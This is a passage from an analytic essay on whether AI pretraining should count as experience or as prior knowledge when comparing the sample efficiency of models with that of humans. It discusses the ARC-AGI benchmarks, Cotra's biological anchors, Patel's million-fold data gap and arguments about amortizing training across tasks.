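The benefit depended on the rule behind the brackets. Training a smaller model on random strings, or on strings whose second half repeats the first, made its later learning of English worse. Strings that imitated the short-range statistics of the brackets without following the rule helped less than the brackets did. Training for too long on brackets also did harm, and the smaller model did best with about 30 million tokens.

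Hu and colleagues also identified which half of the smaller model's attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens, mattered most for brackets. After the model had learned English, they disabled the other half. The model then did much better on English than when they disabled a random half, so it was evidently reusing some of what it had learned for brackets.

Brackets contain no facts about the world, so this is some evidence that training can build part of what Karpathy calls a cognitive core without teaching facts. But the reduction is small compared with the gap between models and children. With a third less text, Llama 3 would still train on about 77,000 times as many words as a child hears by age 13. Hu and colleagues measured the percentage at fewer than two billion tokens, and we don't know whether it would hold for trillions.

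### Taking away what people know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues did the opposite experiment on people in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They made a simple platform game and then changed how it looked without changing how it worked. For example, when a ladder was drawn as a coloured block, players had to discover that they could climb it. People took about 2 minutes to finish the original game and over 20 minutes to finish the most heavily disguised version.

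The most useful expectations were very general ones, such as that objects matter more than the background and that things that look alike behave alike. People took twice as long to play the game when it had new textures, but a reinforcement learning program did about equally well on both versions. The program had started with no information about objects such as ladders, so the new textures did not deprive it of any prior knowledge.

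The tenfold slowdown is better seen as a minimum for how much prior knowledge helped on this game, because the disguise couldn't remove everything players knew. They still knew that pressing keys would move something on the screen and that a game has a goal. The experiment also doesn't show that people and programs learn equally fast once people lose their prior knowledge, since twenty minutes is still very little practice.

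Adults' fast learning therefore also depends on earlier experience, and a fair comparison must count that experience for both the person and the model or for neither. Someone aged 30 who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 10 million minutes. We can say that this person learned the game in 2 minutes or in 10 million, but if we choose 2 minutes, we should compare the person with a model that has already been trained. We should compare a program that starts from random weights with a newborn, though even a newborn has whatever evolution supplied.

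People can break this rule by comparing a model's whole pretraining with the one page of rules a child reads, or by comparing the one page the model reads with everything the child has ever heard.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* cites two other comparisons that show how to count experience the same way for living learners and machines. In one, researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with a transformer's. A newly hatched chick has seen almost nothing, so this largely avoids the problem of earlier experience. The other compares all the practice games of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, with all the games that human professionals have played in history. This counts culture as part of people's experience, since a modern professional learns from books about other people's games.

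### Models that have read only old text

Researchers can leave physics out of a model's training data, but they can't make an adult forget it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, so the system could not have read it in its training data.

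The test would still give the model a lot to start with. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and a first calculation of how gravity bends light. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. In Chollet's terms, the model would have a large prior but would still have to work out a large part for itself. Einstein had access to the same material, so the comparison is fairer than most, although the model would have read far more of it than any physicist could.

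Failure would be harder to interpret, because there is much less old text than new. Göttlich and colleagues announced a family of such models, Ranke-4B, in December 2025. They trained each one on 80 billion tokens from before a cutoff between 1913 and 1946. That is about a 190th of what Meta used for Llama 3, though about 600 times what a 13-year-old has heard. If a model of this size failed to find general relativity, it might simply be too weak. A success would need checking too, because the answer could have leaked in through a wrongly dated document, a modern editor's introduction, or examples that modern people wrote for later stages of training.

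Training a model only on text from before a cutoff date removes only facts. The model still learns English, arithmetic and how to follow an argument from the older text. The experiment can therefore show whether the model needed a particular piece of knowledge, but not how much text it needed to learn to reason.

### Why ordinary pretraining installs both

The derivation for prior-data fitted networks also applies to next-token prediction. If we replace the dataset with the text so far and the hidden answer with the next token, the best possible network gives each token the probability it has under whatever process produced the training text. This assumes the text doesn't repeat much, because a network trained on the same pages many times can predict them better by memorizing them. Under that assumption, ordinary pretraining installs a prior over documents in the same mathematical sense that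 TabPFN's training installs a prior over tables.

TabPFN's program constantly generates new tables, so remembering old ones doesn't help, and the network can improve only by getting better at analysing tables. Web pages describe the same world, so a model that learns from one page that Paris is the capital of France can use the fact on thousands of others. The training objective therefore rewards both storing facts and learning to use the context. McCoy and Griffiths regard the effect of pretraining on a network's biases as an indirect by-product.

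The two kinds of data also differ in how much information they contain. McCoy and Griffiths generated all the data they used to install their prior from a single 21-kilobyte file, which is far smaller than the human genome. Language models train on at least hundreds of gigabytes of text, millions of times the size of that file, and no short program could generate that text. If a program as small as the file could replace most pretraining text, it would be natural to treat pretraining as a prior and count little of it as experience. But the brackets replaced only about a third of the text, for one fairly small model. The rest supplied English words and facts about the world, which children also have to learn from experience.

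## How the ARC-AGI tests treat pretraining

A tester can choose tasks on which extra knowledge shouldn't help, instead of measuring a learner's prior knowledge or removing it. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI, on this principle and published it with his formula for intelligence in 2019. If a person and a machine bring the same relevant knowledge to the puzzles and see the same few examples, the higher scorer should be the better learner, and the tester doesn't have to work out what pretraining contributed.

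### A puzzle and the knowledge it assumes

In the first two versions of the test, a puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and a test grid. Each pair shows a grid before and after the same hidden change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to the test grid. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Every cell of the answer must be right, and the solver must also choose the size of the answer grid, according to *ARC AGI 2*, the guide to the puzzle files.

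In an invented example, the first pair starts with a red shape of three cells and a blue shape of five. Afterwards, the red shape is gone and the blue one is at the bottom of the grid. In the second pair, a green shape of two cells disappears and a yellow one of six drops to the bottom. The test grid has three shapes, of four, five and seven cells. A solver who thinks that only the largest shape remains will draw one shape at the bottom, while a solver who thinks that only the smallest disappears will draw two. Both rules fit both pairs, so a fair puzzle would need a third pair to rule one out.

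To solve this, people need to see touching cells as a shape and compare the sizes of shapes, but they don't need to have read anything. Chollet took his list of permitted knowledge from Core Knowledge theory, in which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke describes abilities that people have at birth or acquire very early. Four of them matter for the puzzles:

- Objects: a group of cells can be one thing, which still exists when it moves or something covers it.
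- Agents: some things pursue goals, like a line that finds its way round obstacles to a target.
- Number: a solver can count small groups and compare or sort them by size.
- Geometry: shapes can be symmetrical, rotated, or inside one another.

*ARC-AGI-3* replaces number with basic physics, such as gravity and bouncing, in the list of prior knowledge that the newest version of the test assumes. It also rules out letters, numerals, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

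ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that a test in written English would put any AI without text pretraining at a disadvantage, along with people who don't know English. Leaving English out limits how much knowledge a solver needs, but a solver that knows more can still use what it knows. For example, a model that has read thousands of worked problems about symmetry may well find symmetry puzzles easier. The human test-takers are adults, who also rely on a lot of earlier experience when they play an unfamiliar game.

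### What each version counts

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 have the same format, and both allow people and machines two attempts at each test grid. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 and often combines several rules in one puzzle. People spend about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Developers can train on the public puzzles as much as they like, but hidden puzzles determine the official scores.

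ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover the goal. ARC Prize tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished it.

The score for each level depends on the number of actions:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the number of actions that a typical successful person took on first meeting the level, and $a$ is the number the AI took. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating people, and later levels count for more. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number of actions, when the level could earn at most 4%.

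| | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on public puzzles or games | Free | Free in the competition, but the official leaderboard aims to leave out specially prepared systems |
| Tries | Two answers per test grid | Every action lowers the score once the AI needs more than people do |
| Reasoning before an answer or action | Adds to the running cost only | Adds to the running cost only |
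| Running cost | Published beside the score | Published beside the score |
| Pretraining | Free | Free |

Counting actions is the closest any version of ARC-AGI comes to measuring experience. ARC Prize says this measures "how much experience with an environment was required", so it counts experience only from the first move of the game.

### Pretraining in the rules

None of ARC Prize's own documents counts pretraining against a system, and one is explicit about this. ARC Prize's testing policy lets outside submissions use models pretrained with any amount of computing or money. Its time and spending limits apply to running the system, which may take up to 12 hours and cost up to $10,000.

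The leaderboards show the cost of each run at retail prices. Those prices may recover some of a company's training costs, but the cost of solving a puzzle doesn't show how much text the model was trained on. Even the limit on running costs is loose. The policy caps ARC Prize's own tests at $10,000 a run, yet its published runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $50,000.

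The yearly competition is much stricter about running costs but no stricter about pretraining. In 2025, systems had no internet access and about $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each. The leading open-source method, the Tiny Recursive Model, needed far more computing than that. But training done before the contest didn't count against the limit. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes a version trained beforehand on 1,280 public puzzles, for 48 hours on four high-end graphics cards, so that it needed only a short final stage of training during the contest.

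A year later, an entrant could use an entire language model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes compressing a model with 176 billion weights to run on four modest graphics cards. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

Under ARC Prize's definitions, experience begins when a system first encounters the task, so pretraining counts as prior knowledge. Chollet's formula for intelligence would divide by that prior knowledge, but ARC-AGI scores don't adjust for it, on the assumption that pretraining helps very little with the tests.

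The ARC-AGI tests are meant to exclude preparation aimed at them. The official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard is for general-purpose models, and a company that offers one commercially must normally earn over $10 million a month. The reason for this threshold is that paying customers give a company a reason to build a model that can do more than solve ARC puzzles. The policy resembles the weaker of the two conditions that Chollet gave Patel, that training information shouldn't be designed to anticipate the test. Models may be trained on any amount of general text.

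### Large pretrained models

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December of that year, a preview of o3, another OpenAI model, scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 wrote long chains of reasoning before it answered.

OpenAI disclosed that it had trained this preview version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, but gave no further details. Some readers suspected that the company had tuned o3 for the test. Others replied that the rules allow training on the public puzzles, which exist to teach solvers the format. Chollet said at the time that nobody had tested a version without ARC training, so he couldn't tell how much the training had contributed. OpenAI said the o3 it released in April 2025 had no ARC training. That version scored 53% at its medium setting,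 but it used less computing than the preview, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of training on the puzzles.

The current leaders have nearly finished all three versions. The first three columns of figures below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the last from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model (November 2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best setup | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
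|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% | not given |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |

No leading model scored above 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September.

Some of the rise came from a change in the test setup. In the standard setup, a model keeps only its written notes from one action to the next. The alternative also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the standard setup made GPT-5.6 Sol forget what it had been doing. Once it could keep its reasoning, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Chollet replied,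 in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that general-purpose settings open to every customer are fair, but software built for the benchmark is not. That seems reasonable, since people also remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score.

GPT-6 Astra needed less interaction than people to learn the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it succeeded. The human median may be somewhat high, because participants earned the same bonus for finishing a game however many actions they took.

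Astra cost much more per game than the human participants. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid participants about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Neither figure includes the cost of the model's pretraining or the participants' upbringing and schooling.

### Small systems trained only on puzzles

Other researchers have tried ARC without any language pretraining, so there is far less earlier learning to argue about.

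CompressARC, the network that trains on one puzzle at a time, searches for the most compact description of the grids it is given and fills in the missing answer to match. This method assumes that whatever makes a short description possible is probably the rule. Its designers also built in some knowledge by making the network treat all colours alike and all rotations alike.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from the startup Sapient Intelligence, and the Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, learn from many puzzles at once. Each runs a small network repeatedly to revise a draft answer. They train on the worked pairs from the test puzzles, but not the test answers, along with many rotated and recoloured copies. These copies also supply prior knowledge, because the network learns from them that colour and orientation usually don't matter.

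| System | Weights | Training data | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | The current puzzle only | 20% | 4% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | About 1,000 public puzzles | 40% | 5% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | Up to 1,280 public puzzles | 45% | 8% |

These scores are for public evaluation puzzles. On hidden ones, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model fell to 32% and 2%.

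The training data is tiny: if each of the 1,280 puzzles had four pairs of full-sized grids, they would contain about 9 million cells, less than a millionth of the number of tokens in Llama 3's pretraining text. But the networks train on the same puzzles repeatedly, for 700,000 steps in the version prepared for the 2025 contest, and those repetitions can also count as experience under Chollet's formula.

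It isn't clear that these networks learn anything general from their training puzzles. When ARC Prize analyzed the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in August 2025, it found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well. Training only on the worked pairs of the evaluation puzzles lowered the score from 41% to just 31%. Most of the network's success therefore came from fitting the puzzles it was tested on.

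A similar result now costs very little. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a small transformer from random weights in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

People can also write the prior knowledge by hand. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program that uses no neural network. It searches for short rules using pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge, and it solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of CPU time each.

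Larger networks without language pretraining have scored higher. Faisal reports that one with 76 million weights scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026. The previous year's winner used a pretrained model with 4 billion weights and scored 24% on the private puzzles. A network trained "from scratch" has had no language pretraining, but it may have been trained on a great many artificial puzzles.

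*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, argues that training on individual puzzles at test time can outperform pretrained models. This was true of older language models such as GPT-4o, but the current leading models score far above every small system.

### General learner or bought skill

The leading systems may score well because pretraining gave them a general ability to learn, which they can apply to puzzles that weren't in the training text. Alternatively, developers may have raised the scores by using more training data, which Chollet warned can increase a system's skill without improving its ability to generalize.

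The second explanation has good support for the first two versions of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. A hidden puzzle would then usually be close to something in the training data. The paper's evidence that something like this has happened comes from Google's Gemini 3. ARC Prize gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC arbitrarily assigns to those numbers.

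Gemini 3 must have learned the code from ARC material in its training data. This could have happened without anyone training it on millions of imitation puzzles, because the public puzzles and discussions of them are widely available on the web. ARC Prize says the overfitting may have been incidental or intentional. Whether it was intentional hardly matters for a test of learning, since either way the model had information about the task beyond Core Knowledge.

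Instructions can also produce skill. On a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% inside software that researchers at Duke University had written for such games. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the software. The researchers had supplied a strategy that suited the first game but not the second.

The latest ARC-AGI-3 results are harder to explain as skill gained in training. ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones, and a model has to work out both the rules and the goal. Astra created a compact notation for each game to record where things were and which moves to make in what order. In a separate test where it could run code, it started a maze game by writing a program to find routes, then added one for fighting guards and another for predicting patrols. This looks like learning from experience, even if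 Astra's skill at programming and planning came from training.

Training on similar games could still have contributed to Astra's result. ARC Prize reports no sign of this but doesn't rule it out. One of its safeguards is to monitor the gap between scores on the public and hidden games. That gap is hard to interpret for ARC-AGI-3 because the April 2026 paper describes the hidden games as significantly harder, while the current testing policy describes the public ones as harder.

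Chollet and ARC Prize have given language models more credit with each advance, but have not attributed the advances to pretraining alone. Chollet called o3's result a real breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but denied that o3 was artificial general intelligence because it still failed some very easy puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* says that reasoning models have "non-zero fluid intelligence". It attributes the advance to reasoning at test time, since base models, which answer without such reasoning, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. After Astra's result, ARC Prize wrote of "meaningful progress towards generalization" and a step change in ability, but did not call Astra general, because the test's games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

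The point about base models is a good argument against the claim that pretraining alone produced a fast learner, but it doesn't show that pretraining is unimportant. CompressARC and the Tiny Recursive Model also adapt at test time, without a pretrained model. They score far below the leading systems, which suggests that pretraining supplies much of what the leading systems' reasoning draws on, though those systems also have far more weights and computing power.

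Some critics think ARC Prize has judged the models too harshly. When it says people can solve 100% of the tasks, it means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of ARC-AGI-1 in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. Measured against those averages, models overtook the average person well before they approached 100%.

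Critics also complain that ARC Prize releases a harder test whenever models master the old one. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, on inventing new ideas, in early 2027. ARC Prize answers that its aim is to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so the test must change as the gap does, and that it never promised a full score would prove general intelligence. This is a fair defence of making new tests, but not a reason to discount models' results on the old ones.

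Vakde's objection bears more directly on how to count pretraining. He considers ARC still unsolved as a test of data efficiency if we exclude language models and systems trained on masses of artificial puzzles. If we count all training from random weights onward, the Tiny Recursive Model's 45% on ARC-AGI-1 is arguably more impressive than GPT-6.2's 98.5%. But the Tiny Recursive Model can only solve grid puzzles, while GPT-6.2 can also write programs and explain its answers, and much of GPT-6.2's training data had nothing to do with grid puzzles.

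## What each choice implies about scaling

Verdicts on scaling also depend on when we start counting training, and they did so before anyone was arguing about the latest models.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Three of the estimates in Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, correspond closely to the ways of counting pretraining.

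The lifetime estimate treats training as growing up. If a brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a person takes $10^9$ seconds (32 years) to become a capable adult, the total is

$$10^{15} \times 10^9 = 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

The evolution estimate treats training as a rerun of natural selection. Cotra assumed that the nervous systems of all the animals in our ancestors' populations together performed around $10^{25}$ operations a second, mostly in very small creatures. Neurons have existed for roughly $10^{16}$ seconds, which gives $10^{41}$ operations.

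The genome estimate lies between these, at about $10^{33}$ operations. It assumes that a network needs about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, roughly 750 million, and that training has to run through a long stretch of simulated life to test each setting.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. The largest training runs since then have probably used more.

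| Estimate | What training corresponds to | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person growing up | $10^{24}$ | 500 times less |
| Genome | Finding a genome's worth of settings | $10^{33}$ | 2 million times more |
| Evolution | All of animal evolution | $10^{41}$ | 200 trillion times more |

If pretraining counts as experience, current training looks very inefficient, because developers have already used 500 human lifetimes of computation on a single model that still can't do everything an adult can. If pretraining replaces evolution, current training looks extremely efficient, because xAI trained Grok 4 with a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution used.

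Cotra put little weight on either extreme, giving 5% to the lifetime estimate and 10% each to the genome and evolution estimates. Most of the rest went to three estimates based on how much training a neural network about as powerful as a brain would need if known trends continued.

These figures count operations, and the gap between people and models is much smaller in operations than in words. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 took

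$$6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

By Cotra's estimate, training Llama 3 took only as many operations as a human brain performs in six lifetimes, though the model read as many words as 115,000 children hear by age 13. If a 32-year-old has heard and read 200 million words, the brain has performed $5 \times 10^{15}$ operations per word, roughly 10,000 times as many as Llama 3 used in training. Most of those operations went to seeing, moving and other brain functions, but the additional computation may still be part of the reason people learn more from each word.

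### The million-fold gap

In June 2026, Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that pretraining should count as experience. He estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this "close to a million fold difference" and concludes that AI has improved mainly because developers have supplied more and better data, with little clear progress in how efficiently models learn from it.

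A million-fold gap requires training on 200 trillion tokens. That is within Patel's range, but 10 trillion tokens would give a 50,000-fold gap, and Llama 3's 15 trillion give a 75,000-fold gap. Whether anything could explain a gap this large matters more than its exact size, and Patel considers three possible explanations.

Patel argues against comparing pretraining to evolution. He says, as he did with Karpathy, that the genome is too small to hold a trained brain, but he also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the genome's size. If pretraining on trillions of tokens did only what evolution did for us, the model should then learn its next skill with about as little instruction and practice as an educated person needs. Instead, Patel says, hundreds of human experts have to write examples and grading criteria for each new skill, and a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or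 thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice.

This is a good argument against using evolution to excuse all of a model's training. It is weaker against the view that learning starts with the prompt, because teaching a skill by changing the weights differs from explaining it in the context window.

Another explanation is that people also learn from their senses. Patel accepts that counting sensory input could raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but he too cites the normal intelligence of blind and deaf people. He adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. That last claim isn't obvious, because a child with signing parents sees a great deal of language that a count of spoken words leaves out.

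The last explanation is size. Patel puts leading models at around 5 trillion weights and the brain at 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and larger networks do learn more from the same text. How much more depends on how a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, changes with size and data. The usual formula comes from a 2022 DeepMind paper known as Chinchilla:

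$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the error that no model can avoid. The paper's constants are $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the size term and the data term are both about 0.084.

An infinitely large network would remove the size term, so we could cut the text until the data term doubled to 0.167 without changing the total loss. Because $\beta$ is small, we would have to cut the text by a factor of about 12, to 1.3 trillion tokens, to double that term. Patel likewise says that even infinite size would save only a factor of about ten. The model would still need 10,000 times as many words as a child hears.

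The calculation extends the formula far beyond the networks DeepMind fitted it to, which had up to about 16 billion weights. The formula also describes training on fresh text. Gülbahar and colleagues tested the effect of size when text is scarce by training ordinary transformers with 13 million to 1.2 billion weights for ten passes over 10 to 100 million words. Larger networks always fitted the training text better, but past a certain size they stopped improving on some tests and got worse on others. The best size depended on the amount of text and on the test. Grammar scores levelled off early, while knowledge of the properties of things kept improving with size. So with current methods, making a network brain-sized would probably do more harm than good if it had only a child-sized body of text to train on.

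### Driving lessons

Patel's other example is driving, which a teenager learns in about 20 hours. He says that even if we count the 16 years of life before the first lesson, Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more data.

The LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives figures for checking this. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system. At 30 miles an hour, that is 333 million hours, about 3,600 times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake, which fits Patel's estimate. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, which at the same speed is only about 70 times a 16-year-old's waking life, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

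The essay argues that most of the gap between people and networks comes from unfair comparisons and practical constraints. In its view, the 30 hours a teenager spends learning to drive only fine-tune a brain that has already had almost two decades of pretraining. The network in the car also has to be small. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights of 4 bits each, while a brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses. The essay reasons that a small network needs more data to make up for its size.

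Byrnes replied in the comments with a comparison in which the machine, like a person, has years of general experience before it learns to drive. Suppose a general learning algorithm spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then got 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes says no existing algorithm could then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have done this already, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

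The essay's author replied that a much larger version of an existing method had a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That is still several hundred times as much driving as a teenager gets. Byrnes's comparison is fairer because it counts earlier experience for both learners, and it suggests that at least part of the gap is real. But nobody has run the experiment at anything close to the size of a brain, so the comparison can't be used to work out how much of the gap comes from the algorithm and how much from the hardware.

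### "The wrong loop"

One reply to Patel, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts his figure but says it is "measuring the wrong loop". It calls pretraining "grotesque", citing the gigawatts of power and thousand attempts per task used to learn one skill, but judges pretraining by the model it produces. The reply argues for measuring what the GPT-3 paper calls the inner loop (in-context learning) instead of the outer loop (pretraining), which Patel measured.

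Patel himself sets out the fuller case for this view in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The argument is that a model is trained once for billions of conversations, so what matters is how quickly it learns within a conversation, and that has clearly been improving. For long jobs, he adds that new employees often take six months to become useful, but a model could perhaps keep that much work in its context window.

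Patel then argues that this won't be enough. The storage a model needs grows with every token in the context window. At Llama 3's 320 kilobytes per token, someone who takes in 2,000 words an hour at work would fill about 850 gigabytes in six months, six times the size of the model's weights. Newer designs compress this a lot, so storage alone may not be a lasting obstacle. His stronger objection is that people learn a job by extracting a few lessons and forgetting the rest, not by keeping a perfect record of it. To do the same, a model would have to change its weights, which would return it to the inefficient kind of learning.

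Cursor, a coding tool, uses online learning to keep updating the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model learns the same task from over 400 million requests a day. One office doesn't produce nearly enough data for a model to learn its habits this way.

Patel also thinks some skills are hard to train in advance. A model can attempt the same programming task a thousand times in identical copies of the software, but it can't run an election campaign a thousand times, and even one campaign takes months to produce a result. A system would have to learn such skills from very few attempts.

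Counting from the trained weights, as the reply proposes, removes the million-fold gap from the calculation but leaves a gap in long-term learning, so the two sides disagree about more than where to start counting. The reply is right that needing so much text for pretraining doesn't make a model slow to pick up a card game, but learning a card game doesn't show that the model could learn a job, as Patel points out.

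### Sharing the cost of pretraining

The claim that training happens once is an argument from amortization, which here means dividing the training data among all the tasks the model later performs. If a model trained on 15 trillion tokens performs a million tasks, each task's share is 15 million tokens. A person's total has to be divided in the same way. A child's 100 million words are 130 million tokens, at 1.3 tokens per word. Someone who does 50 things a day for 55 years also performs about a million tasks, so each task's share is about 130 tokens.

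| How we divide the totals | Model's share | Person's share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 15 trillion tokens | 130 million tokens | 115,000 |
| A million tasks each | 15 million | 130 | 115,000 |
| A million skills for the model, a thousand for the person | 15 million | 130,000 | 115 |
| 115 billion tasks for the model, a million for the person | 130 | 130 | 1 |

Dividing both totals by a million doesn't change the ratio between them. Amortization helps the model only to the extent that the model does more than the person, and the last two rows of the table show two ways it might.

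In the third row, the model has more skills. The numbers are invented, and nobody has a good way of counting skills, but a model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, chemistry and cookery, which no single person can do. This is a fair reason to reduce the gap, because much of the text taught the model things a child never learns. It makes sense to compare how much each needed per skill.

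In the last row, the model just gets used more often. With 100 million users who each set it ten tasks a day, it would reach 115 billion tasks in about four months, and the gap would vanish even though the model had learned nothing in that time. A popular model isn't a better learner than an identical one that nobody uses, so dividing by uses doesn't measure how efficiently the model learned. A company can use it to judge whether a training run was worth its price, and Patel agrees that on this measure companies can be "ludicrously inefficient" and still make money.

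Amortization also fails for anything that only a few people need, because too few users share the cost of training. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist talked about checking slides to see whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so someone would have to train a model for this laboratory's macrophages, then for its next small task, and so on. Human workers are valuable, he says, because nobody has to build a training programme for every part of their job.

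### Training on many specific tasks

Patel's doubt about practice environments, which he later put to Amodei, is also an argument that the inner loop isn't very good. Companies are spending money to teach models to use web browsers and Excel, which is a waste if models will soon learn on the job as people do. If they won't, they are still far from human-level learning. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this training to the expert systems of the 1980s. Companies then paid specialists to write their reasoning down as rules, and now they pay specialists to write examples for a model to imitate.

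Patel acknowledges the counterargument that building a skill in once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it again for every customer. This is a strong reply for browsers and Excel. Even a perfect learner would waste time rereading the Excel manual at the start of each conversation, so a sensible company would train the skill in anyway. The amount of preparation is therefore weak evidence of how well models learn from a prompt. Patel's better evidence is the macrophage example, where preparation isn't practical and a person would just learn.

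One reader of the essay suggested looking at all the copies of a model together. A company's models might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a job, but tens of thousands of copies collecting that data at work could still learn it sooner. The reader noted that this wouldn't work for winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Learning quickly is therefore different from being sample efficient, since such a system could master most office jobs before a trainee finished the first month while still needing 1,000 times as much data.

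Reinforcement learning makes a model's total experience hard to count. A model may write a long chain of reasoning and get only a pass or a fail at the end, which provides at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calculates that the longest chains provide less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Ordinary text can provide up to 17 bits in a single token. If we measured experience from reinforcement learning in tokens, we would mostly be counting the model's own writing. Measuring it in bits would give a much smaller amount of experience, though the training would still use just as much computation.

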